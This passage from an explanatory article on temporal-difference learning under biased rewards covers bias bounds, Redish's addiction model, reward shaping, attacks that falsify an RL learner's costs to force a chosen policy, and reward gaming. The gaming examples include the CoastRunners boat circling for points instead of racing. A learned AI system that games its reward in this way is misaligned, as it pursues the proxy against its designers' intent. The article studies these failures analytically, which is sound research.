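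Double Q-learning can instead underestimate. Suppose the first action is worth 0.5 and its report is 1.5 or −0.5, while the second is still worth 0, with a report of 1 or −1. The correct maximum is 0.5, but a single set of reports gives 0.875 on average. With two sets, we choose the action with the higher report in the first set and take its value from the second. This selects the better action three times out of four, so the expected estimate is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is too low. Van Hasselt proved that the method still converges to the correct values when they are stored in a table, and in the roulette game its estimates came close to them much sooner than Q-learning's did.

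Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver later applied the idea to DQN, the Atari program that clips its rewards, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016). The median score over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. Noisy rewards can't explain the overestimation in these games, because the game software supplies the exact score. Any error in the estimates can inflate the maximum over actions, including errors from shared parameters.

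Combining shared weights with a choice of actions also weakens the convergence guarantee. Linear Q-learning can diverge, but Liu and colleagues report that its weights approach a bounded region with suitable exploration and step sizes. Their paper gives the first rate at which this happens with probability one. They also mention SARSA, which learns the values of the actions the learner actually takes while its policy changes with its estimates. The weights of linear SARSA can wander within a bounded region forever, whatever the step sizes.

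### An open problem about ordinary step sizes

Even for tables, the algorithms that theorists analyse differ from those that people run. For example, early proofs often let the step size depend on the number of visits to the current state, but most practitioners base it on the total number of steps. For discounted TD learning in a table, both choices converge under standard conditions.

The choice of clock can matter when the goal is the average reward per step, without discounting. The learner then estimates the average reward J and a differential value for each state, which is the expected sum of all later rewards minus J. In the original two-state process, J is 0.5, and the differential values are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, up to a constant that can be added to both. Differential TD learning uses the error

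δ = R − Ĵ + V̂(s′) − V̂(s),

and changes V̂(s) by αδ and Ĵ by ηαδ, where the constant η sets how fast the estimate of the average reward moves. In 2021 Wan and colleagues proved that this converges for any positive η, but only with step sizes based on visits to each state.

Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026) proved the same in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* for ordinary step sizes when the learner follows the policy it evaluates. For off-policy data, they could prove it only in special cases, such as when η is sufficiently small. In a test on a five-by-five grid, the method converged for a wide range of η that their explicit bound did not cover, so the restriction may be unnecessary.

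The restriction turned out to be necessary. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, constructed a process with 25 states in which all rewards are zero. Under the policy the learner evaluates, the process usually stays in a normal state. Occasionally it moves to one of 23 failure states, then to a shared recovery state, and back to normal. The data come from a policy that spends about 96% of its time in the normal state and 1/550 of its time in each of the other states.

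With ordinary step sizes, each state's average correction is proportional to how often the data contain that state. In discounted learning with a table, this never turns a stable system into an unstable one. In the average-reward method, every TD error also contains Ĵ, which links all the states, and unequal proportions can then cause growing oscillations. For this process, Antrobius and Zhang reduced the question to a cubic equation. Writing t for 550η, the averaged updates are stable exactly when

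(t − 1)(t − 3) > 0.

They are therefore unstable for η between 1/550 and 3/550, and stable again above that. With ordinary step sizes and η = 2/550, the estimates oscillated and grew in all ten simulation runs. With step sizes based on visits to each state, the estimates are proven to converge for the same process.

Such processes are probably rare, since Antrobius and Zhang failed to find one by random search and had to design one by hand. They proved that the averaged updates are unstable, but nobody has proved that the noisy algorithm diverges with probability one.

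## Where do the estimates go when the feedback is systematically wrong?

When rewards are misleading, a TD learner's estimates can settle on the wrong values or never settle at all. With a fixed policy and values stored in a table, a stable bias in the rewards makes the estimates settle on the wrong values. They fail to settle only if the bias keeps changing or an error enters the update somewhere other than the reward.

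### The error is the value of the bias

Suppose that the reports in state s average r(s) + b(s), where the bias b(s) stays the same throughout the run. Measured from this mean, the noise in the reports again averages zero given the history. The convergence proof by Jaakkola and colleagues needs nothing more, so it still holds with r + b in place of r. The estimates converge with probability one to the solution of

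V̂ = r + b + γPV̂, which is V̂ = (I − γP)⁻¹(r + b) = V + (I − γP)⁻¹b.

Let x be the error at the limit, V̂ − V. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the biased one gives

x = b + γPx.

The error in the value estimates satisfies the Bellman equation with the bias in place of the reward. The error in a state is therefore the expected discounted sum of the biases from that state onward. Because the matrix I − γP is invertible, any nonzero bias leaves an error in at least one state.

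Take the two-state process again, with reports that are correct in A and 0.2 too high in B. The average bias over the two states is 0.1, so the average error is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The errors in the two states are then

x(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and x(B) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1,

and the estimates converge to 6.4 and 5.6 instead of 5.5 and 4.5. The learner overvalues A by 0.9 although every report it receives in A is correct. Most of the error in B also comes from later visits to B, and only 0.2 of it from the current report.

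How large can the error get? Since averaging with P cannot increase the largest error, the equation x = b + γPx gives

max|x| ≤ max|b| + γ max|x|, so max|x| ≤ max|b|/(1 − γ).

A constant bias reaches this bound. If every report is 0.2 too high, every estimate ends up 0.2 × 10 = 2 too high at γ = 0.9, and 20 too high at γ = 0.99. Other biases of the same size do less damage:

| Bias in A | Bias in B | Error in A | Error in B |
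|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last row, each next state is A or B with equal probability, so future biases cancel, just as the errors averaged zero over all visits in the earlier example. The cancellation depends on how often the process switches between A and B. If the process stayed in its current state with probability 0.99 at each step, many biases of the same sign would accumulate during a run of visits to B, and the errors in the last row would be −1.7 and 1.7.

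Averaged over the visits of a long run, the error equals the average bias divided by 1 − γ, regardless of how the process mixes. A faulty sensor in a rarely visited state therefore has little effect on the average error, but it can still have a large effect on the estimates for that state and for the states that usually lead to it.

More data does not correct any of these errors. For the earlier learner that knew the transition probabilities, 10,000 visits to each state reduced the random uncertainty in the estimate for A to 0.07, but the bias in B would still leave an error of 0.9. That error exceeds the random uncertainty after about 60 visits to each state.

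### Why the TD errors look normal

The TD error is the only signal that a TD learner has about its own accuracy, and a stable bias leaves no trace in its average. In the example, the estimates settle at 6.4 and 5.6, whose average is 6. The average TD errors there are

1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6.4 = 0 in A, and 0.2 + 0.9 × 6 − 5.6 = 0 in B.

Individual TD errors look no worse than they would with a perfect sensor. They are 0.36 or −0.36, depending on the next state, instead of 0.45 or −0.45. They are smaller because the biased sensor brings the two estimates closer together, so it matters less which state comes next.

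Suppose we set the estimates to the correct values, 5.5 and 4.5. The average TD error in B becomes 0.2, so the estimates start to move away from those values. In general, the average TD error at the true values equals the bias b(s), so TD learning changes correct estimates wherever the sensor is biased.

As with the faulty counter in the random walk, the estimates are the correct values for a different process. In this case, that process has true rewards of 1 in A and 0.2 in B.

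### Does a longer target help?

A larger λ does not remove a sensor's bias, as noted earlier, and with a table it does not even change the limit. The target relies less on biased estimates but contains more biased rewards. With a constant bias of 1 and γ = 0.9, the two effects balance exactly:

| λ | Bias that the rewards add to the target | Share of the existing error that the target keeps | Final error |
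|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for linear estimates with shared weights. Their subject is an attacker who tampers with the learner's feedback, for instance by feeding false GPS positions to a vehicle that computes its costs from its distance to a destination. The learner estimates future costs instead of rewards, which changes only the sign. Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the attacker always replaces the cost of a given state and action by the same false number. They show that TD(λ) then still converges, provided the false costs are bounded, and that the limits shift by no more than

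root mean square shift ≤ root mean square bias/(1 − γ),

where both averages are over the visits of a long run. The bound does not contain λ.

The proof follows the two effects in the table. Let β be the root mean square bias and x the root mean square shift at the limit. The bias m steps ahead enters the target with weight (γλ)ᵐ, so all the biases together contribute at most β/(1 − γλ). The shift in the learner's own estimates contributes at most γ(1 − λ)x/(1 − γλ). Fitting the weights to these targets cannot make the shift larger. (Huang and Zhu's written proof omits this fitting step, but the bound holds with it included.) Therefore

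(1 − γλ)x ≤ β + γ(1 − λ)x, which simplifies to (1 − γ)x ≤ β.

Huang and Zhu conclude that the choice of λ does not affect how robust the algorithm is. That is true of the worst case if the features can represent a constant, because a constant bias then reaches the bound for every λ. In other cases, the shift can depend on λ. For example, the one-weight learner from the previous section estimates θ for A and 2θ for B. With the bias of 0.2 in B, the bound is 1.41 for every λ, but the shift is 0.67 for TD(0) and 0.98 for TD(1).

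The bias even improves the TD(0) estimates in this example. They were far too low, at 1.05 and 2.11, and the bias raises them to 1.47 and 2.95. Huang and Zhu's bound on the total error adds the effect of the bias to the error that the features cause. That is appropriate for a guarantee, but in practice the two effects can partly cancel.

Shared weights can also carry a bias from one state to another when the process rarely gets from one to the other. In Huang and Zhu's case study, the process moves left or right with equal probability along a row of 20 states, and stays where it is if a move would take it off the end. Costs rise from 1 at the ends to 10 in the middle, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learner fits a quadratic curve with three weights. The attacker changes only the cost in the last state, from 1 to 20. After 100,000 steps, the estimates for many other states were also far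 off, with both λ = 0 and λ = 1.

With a table, the false cost would mainly affect estimates near its source, adding about 71 for the last state, 7 for the state five places away, and almost nothing at the far end. The quadratic curve cannot change at one end only. With TD(1), its estimates converge to values about 51 higher in the last state, about 8 higher in the first state, 19 places away, and up to 6 lower in between.

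*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) had already shown that tabular Q-learning also converges when the costs are consistently false. The largest error in the action values is again at most the largest bias in the costs divided by 1 − γ. A small bias therefore cannot cause an arbitrarily large error in the values, but it may still change the learner's choices.

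### One false report in a thousand

All these bounds depend on the size of the bias, which is the average error, so a sensor that is nearly always right can still have a large bias if its rare errors are big enough.

Maity and Mitra study this case with a contamination rate ε, the probability that an arbitrary number replaces the reward report. For their first theorem, they assume that the learner receives the true mean reward r(s) with probability 1 − ε and a fixed false number C(s) otherwise. The mean report is then (1 − ε)r(s) + εC(s). Since the limit of TD(0) is linear in the mean reports,

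limit = (1 − ε) × limit with true rewards + ε × limit with rewards C.

The attacker controls the second term and can make it large enough to outweigh a small ε. Maity and Mitra therefore conclude that for any ε above zero, and any limit the weights can express, some choice of C makes TD(0) converge to that limit with probability one. The theorem covers linear estimates with independent features, including tables with one value per state. It assumes that the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and that the chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

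Suppose that one report in a thousand from B in the two-state process reads 200 instead of 0. The mean report in B is then 0.2, and the limits are again 6.4 and 5.6. With larger false reports at the same rate, an attacker can make the estimates converge to any other pair of values. For the estimates to converge to 0 for A and 100 for B, the mean reports must be −45 in A and 55 in B. False reports of −45,999 in A and 55,000 in B produce these means when ε = 0.001.

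An attacker must know the true rewards and the transition probabilities to choose these numbers, and Maity and Mitra assume that the attacker does. An ordinary fault would not be designed to drive the estimates to a particular limit, but it could still move them a long way. In a simulation with ε = 0.001, Maity and Mitra found that TD(0) could have a large mean squared error.

The average TD error is zero here as well, but only because a rare false report offsets the correct ones. With the estimates at 6.4 and 5.6, the 999 correct reports from B give an average TD error of −0.2, and the false one gives 199.8. Between false reports, the estimate for B therefore drifts down towards a better value. With a step size of 0.01, the next false report pushes it back up by about 2. In a short run of 500 visits to B, there is a 61% chance that every report is correct and this push never happens.

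The theorem holds only if false reports can be arbitrarily large. If all reports, true and false, must lie between 0 and 1, the bias cannot exceed ε and the error cannot exceed ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.01 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9. The error of a plain TD learner therefore depends on the contamination rate multiplied by the size of the false reports. Maity and Mitra's robust version of TD(0) removes this dependence on size.

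### When the estimates never settle

So far the bias in each state has had a fixed long-run average. Without one, the estimates may have nothing to converge to.

The simplest example has one state and no future rewards to predict, so with step size 1/n the estimate is the average of all reports so far. The sensor reads 1 too high on the first report, 1 too low on the next two, 1 too high on the next four, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

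| Reports so far | Bias in the latest block | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 7 | +1 | 0.43 |
| 15 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 31 | +1 | 0.35 |
| 63 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 127 | +1 | 0.34 |

The error swings between about 1/3 and −1/3 forever. Each block is slightly longer than all earlier blocks together, so it can undo their effect. If the blocks all had the same length, each new one would change the average less, and the error would go to zero. An alternating bias is therefore harmless in the long run if it alternates at a steady pace, as with the rater whose mood flips with a fixed probability at every step.

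Steps of n^(−0.7), which did so well in Rawat's simulation, make the swings worse because they give more weight to recent reports. From about the thousandth report on, the estimate ends every block within 0.01 of the full bias, so its error swings between about 1 and −1. The difference between step sizes is larger for a state that always returns to itself with γ = 0.9. With step size 1/n, the estimate moves so slowly at this discount factor that it swings by only about 0.35 in either direction, although the same slowness is a handicap when rewards are unbiased. With n^(−0.7), the swings approach 10, which is the error that a constant bias of 1 would cause.

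The error stays bounded even in these examples. If the bias never exceeds some number B in size, the errors in a table eventually stay within about B/(1 − γ), whether or not they settle, by the same argument as for a stable bias. The estimates can grow without limit only if the bias does. This would happen if a rater became more generous by 0.001 with every report, indefinitely. With one state, no future rewards and step size 1/n, the error would always be about half the current bias.

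### A TD error that learning cannot cancel

Estimates can also grow without bound when a small, constant disturbance enters the TD error itself. The best-known example is a model of drug addiction.

Wolfram Schultz's team found that cells releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, fire in a burst when an animal receives a surprising reward. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues recognised this as the pattern of the TD error, which disappears once the estimates match the rewards. But cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expects the drug.

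In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, added this effect to a TD learner. Let D be the size of the surge that the drug produces. Leaving out the details of how the model treats delays, the TD error on receiving the drug is

δ = max( R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) + D, D ).

Because of the maximum, δ can never fall below D. Every dose therefore raises the estimate by at least the step size times D, and the estimate never converges because no value makes the average TD error zero. Without the maximum, D would act like an addition to the reward. The estimate would rise until the ordinary part of the TD error reached −D and then stay there, as with any other stable bias.

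Redish's simulations used a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. Suppose nothing follows the drug and the step size is 0.1. Without the maximum, the estimate settles at 1.025, an error of 2.5%. With the maximum, the estimate rises quickly to about 1 and then by another 0.0025 with every dose. It passes 2 after roughly 400 more doses and 11 after roughly 4,000. Step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions would slow the growth but not stop it.

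In the model, early use depends on the drug's ordinary reward, while later compulsion depends on the small surge that accumulates. The more doses the simulated learner had taken, the larger an alternative reward had to be to compete with the drug.

Redish called it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit, since the body compensates for repeated doses. A variant of the model weakens both the reward and the surge by 1% with each dose. The surges then sum to no more than 100 times the first one, so the values stay finite. Redish reports that this variant otherwise behaved similarly. The infinite value is therefore the least important part of the model for biology, and the claim to test is that even a fully expected drug dose produces a positive TD error.

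### The test with cocaine

One of Redish's predictions was that blocking, an effect Leon Kamin described in 1969, would not occur with cocaine. In blocking, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. Then the light and a tone appear together, again followed by food. The animal learns little or nothing about the tone, because the light already predicts the food and no TD error remains to learn from. If cocaine always produces a positive TD error, an animal given cocaine instead of food should learn about the tone as well.

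In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found that, contrary to prediction, blocking did occur with cocaine in rodents. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not fit this prediction either.

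In *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) accepted that the blocking prediction was wrong and changed the model. Their learner measures every reward against a baseline, which normally equals the average reward. Each dose of cocaine also raises the baseline slightly, up to a maximum. They based this addition on experiments in which rats with extended access to cocaine needed stronger stimulation to activate their reward system, while rats with limited access did not.

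In Dezfouli and colleagues' model, the rising baseline offsets the surge, so the TD error is no longer always positive. In the simulations, the value of the drug rose, levelled off and then declined somewhat with long use. This is the first kind of failure, in which the value is wrong but finite. The model predicts blocking. Unlike the 2004 model, it also predicts that long-term users respond less to ordinary rewards.

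Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, defended the original idea and argued that cocaine was a poor drug to test it with. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine already released, but it inhibits the firing of dopamine cells. The TD error seems to correspond to short bursts of this firing, which nicotine increases. The team therefore repeated the test with nicotine and food, using 134 rats.

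Rats in the blocking groups received the reward with one cue for ten days, then with that cue and a second one for four more. In the comparison groups, the first cue never came with the reward, so it could not block the second. Afterwards the rats could press a lever that switched on the second cue. The figures below are the share of presses on this lever rather than an inactive one, so 0.5 means no preference.

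| Reward | First cue predicted the reward | First cue did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The first cue clearly reduced learning about the second when the reward was food, but made no significant difference when it was nicotine. Jaffe and colleagues took the nicotine result as an absence of blocking. But neither nicotine group's preference for the second cue differed reliably from 0.5, so the rats may have learned nothing about that cue even when nothing blocked it. In that case, the comparison cannot show whether blocking occurred. The difference between food and nicotine also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

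The stronger evidence comes from the quarter of the nicotine rats that had pressed most for the first cue. They also pressed for the second cue, with a share of 0.74, compared with 0.50 in the lowest quarter. With food, the highest and lowest quarters did not differ on the second cue. Redish's model predicts this pattern if only some animals are vulnerable. However, the highest quarter contained just seven rats, and Jaffe and colleagues selected them by their response to the first test, which was very similar to the second.

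Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, replies to the failed tests mainly by pointing to this vulnerable minority. Only a small proportion of the animals and people that take drugs fail to cut back when the cost rises. On this view, Panlilio's and Marks's experiments mostly measured animals that were not addicted. Redish describes the nicotine result as "exactly as predicted" and says that most of the nicotine rats showed normal blocking, but the comparison group learned weakly, which makes that hard to establish.

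The model's third prediction has more support. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the drug, dopamine should rise twice, first at the cue and again at the drug. Aragona and colleagues observed both rises in 2009. However, the rises occurred in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, whereas the model has a single dopamine signal.

The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, since any animal that shows blocking can count as not addicted. A fair test would first have to identify the vulnerable animals by some other measure. One candidate is whether a rat chooses cocaine over saccharin, a sweetener that most rats prefer. As of 2021, Redish wrote, nobody knew whether the rats that choose cocaine show blocking.

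## When does a biased signal change what the learner does?

A learner that chooses actions uses its values to compare the options, so errors in those values do no harm if the best action still has the highest value. If the learner only predicts, any error in its values is a failure.

In most of the examples so far, a coin flip determined whether the two-state process moved to A or B, but here the learner chooses. At each step it picks A, where the true reward is 1, or B, where it is 0. With γ = 0.9, picking A every time is worth 10 and picking B every time is worth 0. The value of an action is the expected discounted sum of true rewards if the learner takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. A is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The learner acts well as long as its estimate for A stays above its estimate for B.

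### Rescaled rewards and constant bonuses

Suppose that a true reward of r produces a mean report of kr + c, where k is positive and both numbers are the same everywhere. In a task that never ends, a policy with true value V then seems to be worth

kV + c/(1 − γ),

because the constant arrives at every step whatever the learner does. This formula preserves the order of the policies. If every report is 0.2 too high, the two action values come out as 12 and 11 instead of 10 and 9, and the learner still picks A.

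Random flips of 0/1 rewards work the same way. Let e₀ be the probability that a true 0 arrives as a 1, and e₁ the probability that a true 1 arrives as a 0. The mean report is e₀ when the true reward is 0 and 1 − e₁ when it is 1, so in both cases it equals

e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)r.

The factor in front of r is positive as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1. With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, the mean reports are 0.7 in A and 0.1 in B, so the learner picks A. The gap between the mean reports shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which makes it harder to detect in the noise. If the rates sum to exactly 1, the reports contain no information about the reward, and if they sum to more than 1, the learner prefers the worse state.

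The error rates must also be the same in every state. If the sensor in B turned nine out of ten 0s into 1s while the sensor in A still had e₁ = 0.3, the mean reports would be 0.9 in B and 0.7 in A, and the learner would pick B.

### When the learner can end the task

A constant bonus is harmless unless the learner can influence how many times it collects the bonus. Over T steps, a bonus of c adds up to c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which grows with T.

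A robot can finish a job at any time for a reward of 1, or carry on for a reward of 0 per step, so it should finish at once. If every reported reward is 0.2 too high and the discount factor is 0.9, finishing seems to be worth 1.2, while carrying on forever seems to be worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the robot never finishes. Any constant overstatement above 1/9 has the same effect.

A constant penalty can make a learner give up too soon. Suppose the robot has to work for ten steps to earn the reward of 1, which is worth 0.39 after discounting. If every report is 0.2 too low, the ten discounted penalties add up to 1.30, so the job seems to be worth −0.92. The robot will learn to quit immediately, even if quitting also brings a penalty of 0.2.

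### Bonuses that cancel

Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a 1999 paper with the same title, show how this can go wrong. A bicycle has to travel along a short row of places to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Each round trip therefore adds 1 to the total, so without discounting, going back and forth forever gives more reward than reaching the goal.

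In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, but did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

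[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on the starting state, which the learner's actions cannot change. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal as a result.

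For the bicycle, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still add 3 to the reward for each step forward, but now they also subtract 3 for each step back. A round trip therefore gives a total reward of -2, the same as without any bonus.

If the bonuses stop when the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. The robot's constant bonus went wrong because it violated this condition. A constant potential of −c/(1 − γ) produces a bonus of exactly c at every step, so a bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a potential of −2. The step that finishes the job should therefore have a bonus of 0 − (−2) = 2 instead of 0.2. With that bonus, finishing is worth 3 and carrying on forever is worth 2, so the difference is 1, the same as with the true rewards.

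Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result on potentials in 1975. More biases are safe when the task is known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task. In the choice between A and B, for instance, any bias is harmless if it leaves the mean report from A above the mean report from B.

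### Taste as an early estimate of nutrition

A potential helps most when it is close to the true value of each state, because the learner then receives much of the information about distant rewards immediately. Peter Dayan has suggested that the pleasure of eating works this way.

Psychologists distinguish "liking" a food, which they measure in animals by facial reactions, from "wanting" it, which is the motivation to get it. One can occur without the other, as in addicts who want a drug they no longer enjoy. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) notes that an animal needs nutrition but has to wait for digestion to find out how nutritious a food was. Taste provides an early guess. In the model, the potential rises when the animal tastes the food and returns to zero when the gut signals the food's actual nutritional value. Dayan compares liking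 to a loan, since the animal receives a bonus at the first taste and loses the same amount later.

One simulation used three flavours whose taste and nutritional value did not always match:

| Flavour | Potential from taste | Reward from digestion | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly, ends highest |
| Very sweet, not nutritious | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
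| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

The sweet but worthless flavour misleads the learner only temporarily. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction in animals. In another simulation, the taste signal faded before digestion was complete. The value of the state before the food rose quickly, dipped between about 200 and 400 trials, and then recovered.

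The bias disappears only if the animal subtracts the bonus from the right food. Dayan cites experiments in which animals received nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart and often credited the effects to the wrong pellet. If the later subtraction went to the wrong food, the sweet food would keep its bonus, and the early guess would become a lasting bias.

Some evidence from the brain fits the idea. Tellez and colleagues found that sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value, released as much dopamine as sugar in one part of the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. Dayan cautions that dopamine's exact role in liking and wanting is still unsettled.

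### How large must a bias be?

Most sensor faults are neither a rescaling nor a difference of potentials, but they can still be too small to change what the learner does. Huang and Zhu showed that false costs shift the learned action values by at most max|b|/(1 − γ), and used this bound to work out how much falsification an attacker needs.

Suppose the best action in some state is worth g more than another. To reverse their order, the bias has to change the difference by g, so it must shift at least one of the two values by g/2. No bias can do this if

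max|b| < (1 − γ)g/2.

If g is the smallest such gap in any state, a bias below this limit cannot change the learned policy. Huang and Zhu state the result for an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. Let D be the smallest change in the action values that would make that policy the best one. The attack cannot succeed if the falsification stays below (1 − γ)D, and they call the set of false costs below this bound the robust region.

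The gap between A and B is 1, so any bias below 0.05 is guaranteed to be harmless. The order actually changes only when the two errors together close the gap. If they are equal and opposite, A must read 0.5 too low and B 0.5 too high, which is ten times the guaranteed bound. The guarantee is cautious because the learner can choose again at every step, so it faces the same biased future whichever option it picks now, and that future adds the same amount to both values.

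The guarantee becomes exact if the learner picks A or B once and then stays there forever. The values are then 10 and 0, so the gap is 10 and the formula gives 0.5, the smallest bias that can reverse the order.

Huang and Zhu also give the exact condition for an attack to succeed. In every state, following the attacker's policy must look better than taking any other action once and then returning to that policy. This condition is linear in the false costs, so an attacker who knows the process can use standard software to find the smallest falsification that meets it. The attacker may not need access to every state. For example, it can lure the learner to B by raising the reports in B above 1 without changing those in A.

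If two actions are almost equally good, even a tiny bias can reverse their order. But choosing the slightly worse action then costs little, and a similar argument limits the damage from any bias. For a fixed policy, the apparent value differs from the true value by at most max|b|/(1 − γ). The learner ends up with the policy that has the highest apparent value. At worst, this policy looks better than it is by the full amount, while the truly best policy looks worse than it is by the same amount. Therefore

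loss in true value ≤ 2·max|b|/(1 − γ).

### Choice favours the states with flattering errors

Suppose the reports are 0.6 too low in A and 0.6 too high in B, as in an earlier example. When a coin flip determined the state, this bias put the estimates in the wrong order, but no action depended on them.

A learner that makes its own choices receives a reward of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, so always picking A seems to be worth 4 and always picking B seems to be worth 6. Once it has learned this, the learner stays in B forever, where its true return is 0 instead of the 10 it would earn in A. The bound allows a loss of 12. Errors just above 0.5 cause the same loss of 10, and the bound is then just above 10, so no smaller bound could hold in general.

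The sensor errors are the same in both cases, but they no longer cancel because the learner now visits only B. The average error becomes 0.6, and the learner's estimate of its future reward is 6 too high. In general, a learner that maximises the observed reward tends to visit both states with high true rewards and states where the sensor reads too high, and the sensor's reports do not distinguish between them.

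More options make this problem worse. Suppose one state has a true reward of 0.8 and a perfect sensor. Every other state is worthless and has a faulty sensor that always reads 1 or always reads −1, with equal probability, so the faults average zero across the sensors. With one faulty state, the learner has a 50% chance of abandoning the good state. With ten, the chance is 99.9%, because one sensor stuck at 1 is enough. Q-learning overestimates the maximum of noisy estimates for a similar reason, but more data removes that error, whereas here it makes the learner more certain to find a sensor stuck at 1.

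A bias can also do damage during learning without changing the final policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when a change of policy can raise one reward while lowering another. If the learner can choose its actions with any probabilities, such a change always exists unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies the same way. For example, suppose there is a third state C with a true reward of 0.01, and the observed rewards are 0.01 for B and 0 for C. This bias is well within the robust region, so A remains the best choice. But if a learner switches from C to B before discovering A, its observed reward rises while its true reward falls.

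### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real learner that found such a reward, the boat-racing program mentioned earlier. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress in the race. OpenAI had assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and used the game in an internal benchmark.

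The program circled in a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and it timed its turns to hit each one as soon as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was also higher than anyone could achieve by completing the course normally. The learning algorithm had therefore worked, and a better one would not have helped.

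DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as shaping rewards that do not come from a potential. The boat gains points by circling the lagoon back to where it started, whereas bonuses from a potential would cancel over the lap. This single demonstration shows that ordinary training can find such loops without an attacker, but not how often they occur in practice.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. However, people who train a program with rewards also tend to create loops.

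### Loops of praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, untrained people taught a simulated robot a new task by giving it rewards. Their feedback was biased towards positive rewards. They also used rewards to guide the robot's next action, but the algorithm treated every reward as a judgement on what the robot had just done.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, identified the trouble that generous feedback causes and named it the "positive circuits" problem. Imagine a robot that is one step from a door. Its trainer gives 1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away, and the training ends when the robot goes through. Going through earns 1. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

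(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²),

which is 2.1 at γ = 0.9, so the robot never goes through the door. At γ = 0.75 it is only 0.57, and the robot finishes. The switch happens at about γ = 0.82. At γ = 0.9, the trainer could also break the loop by making the punishment larger than 0.71.

This may explain a pattern in earlier work. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) points out that designers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a program calculates the rewards, but that studies with human trainers had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One study used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead had a weight of 0.13. Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER, used γ = 0. It takes whichever action the trainer is expected to praise most and ignores later rewards, so the reward it could collect by repeating a loop does not affect its choice.

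Knox and Stone tested these choices in six experiments, four new user studies and two based on data they already had. In tasks that ended at a goal, their results favoured short-sighted learning. But a short-sighted learner cannot plan, so the trainer has to teach the right action in every situation instead of just rewarding the goal.

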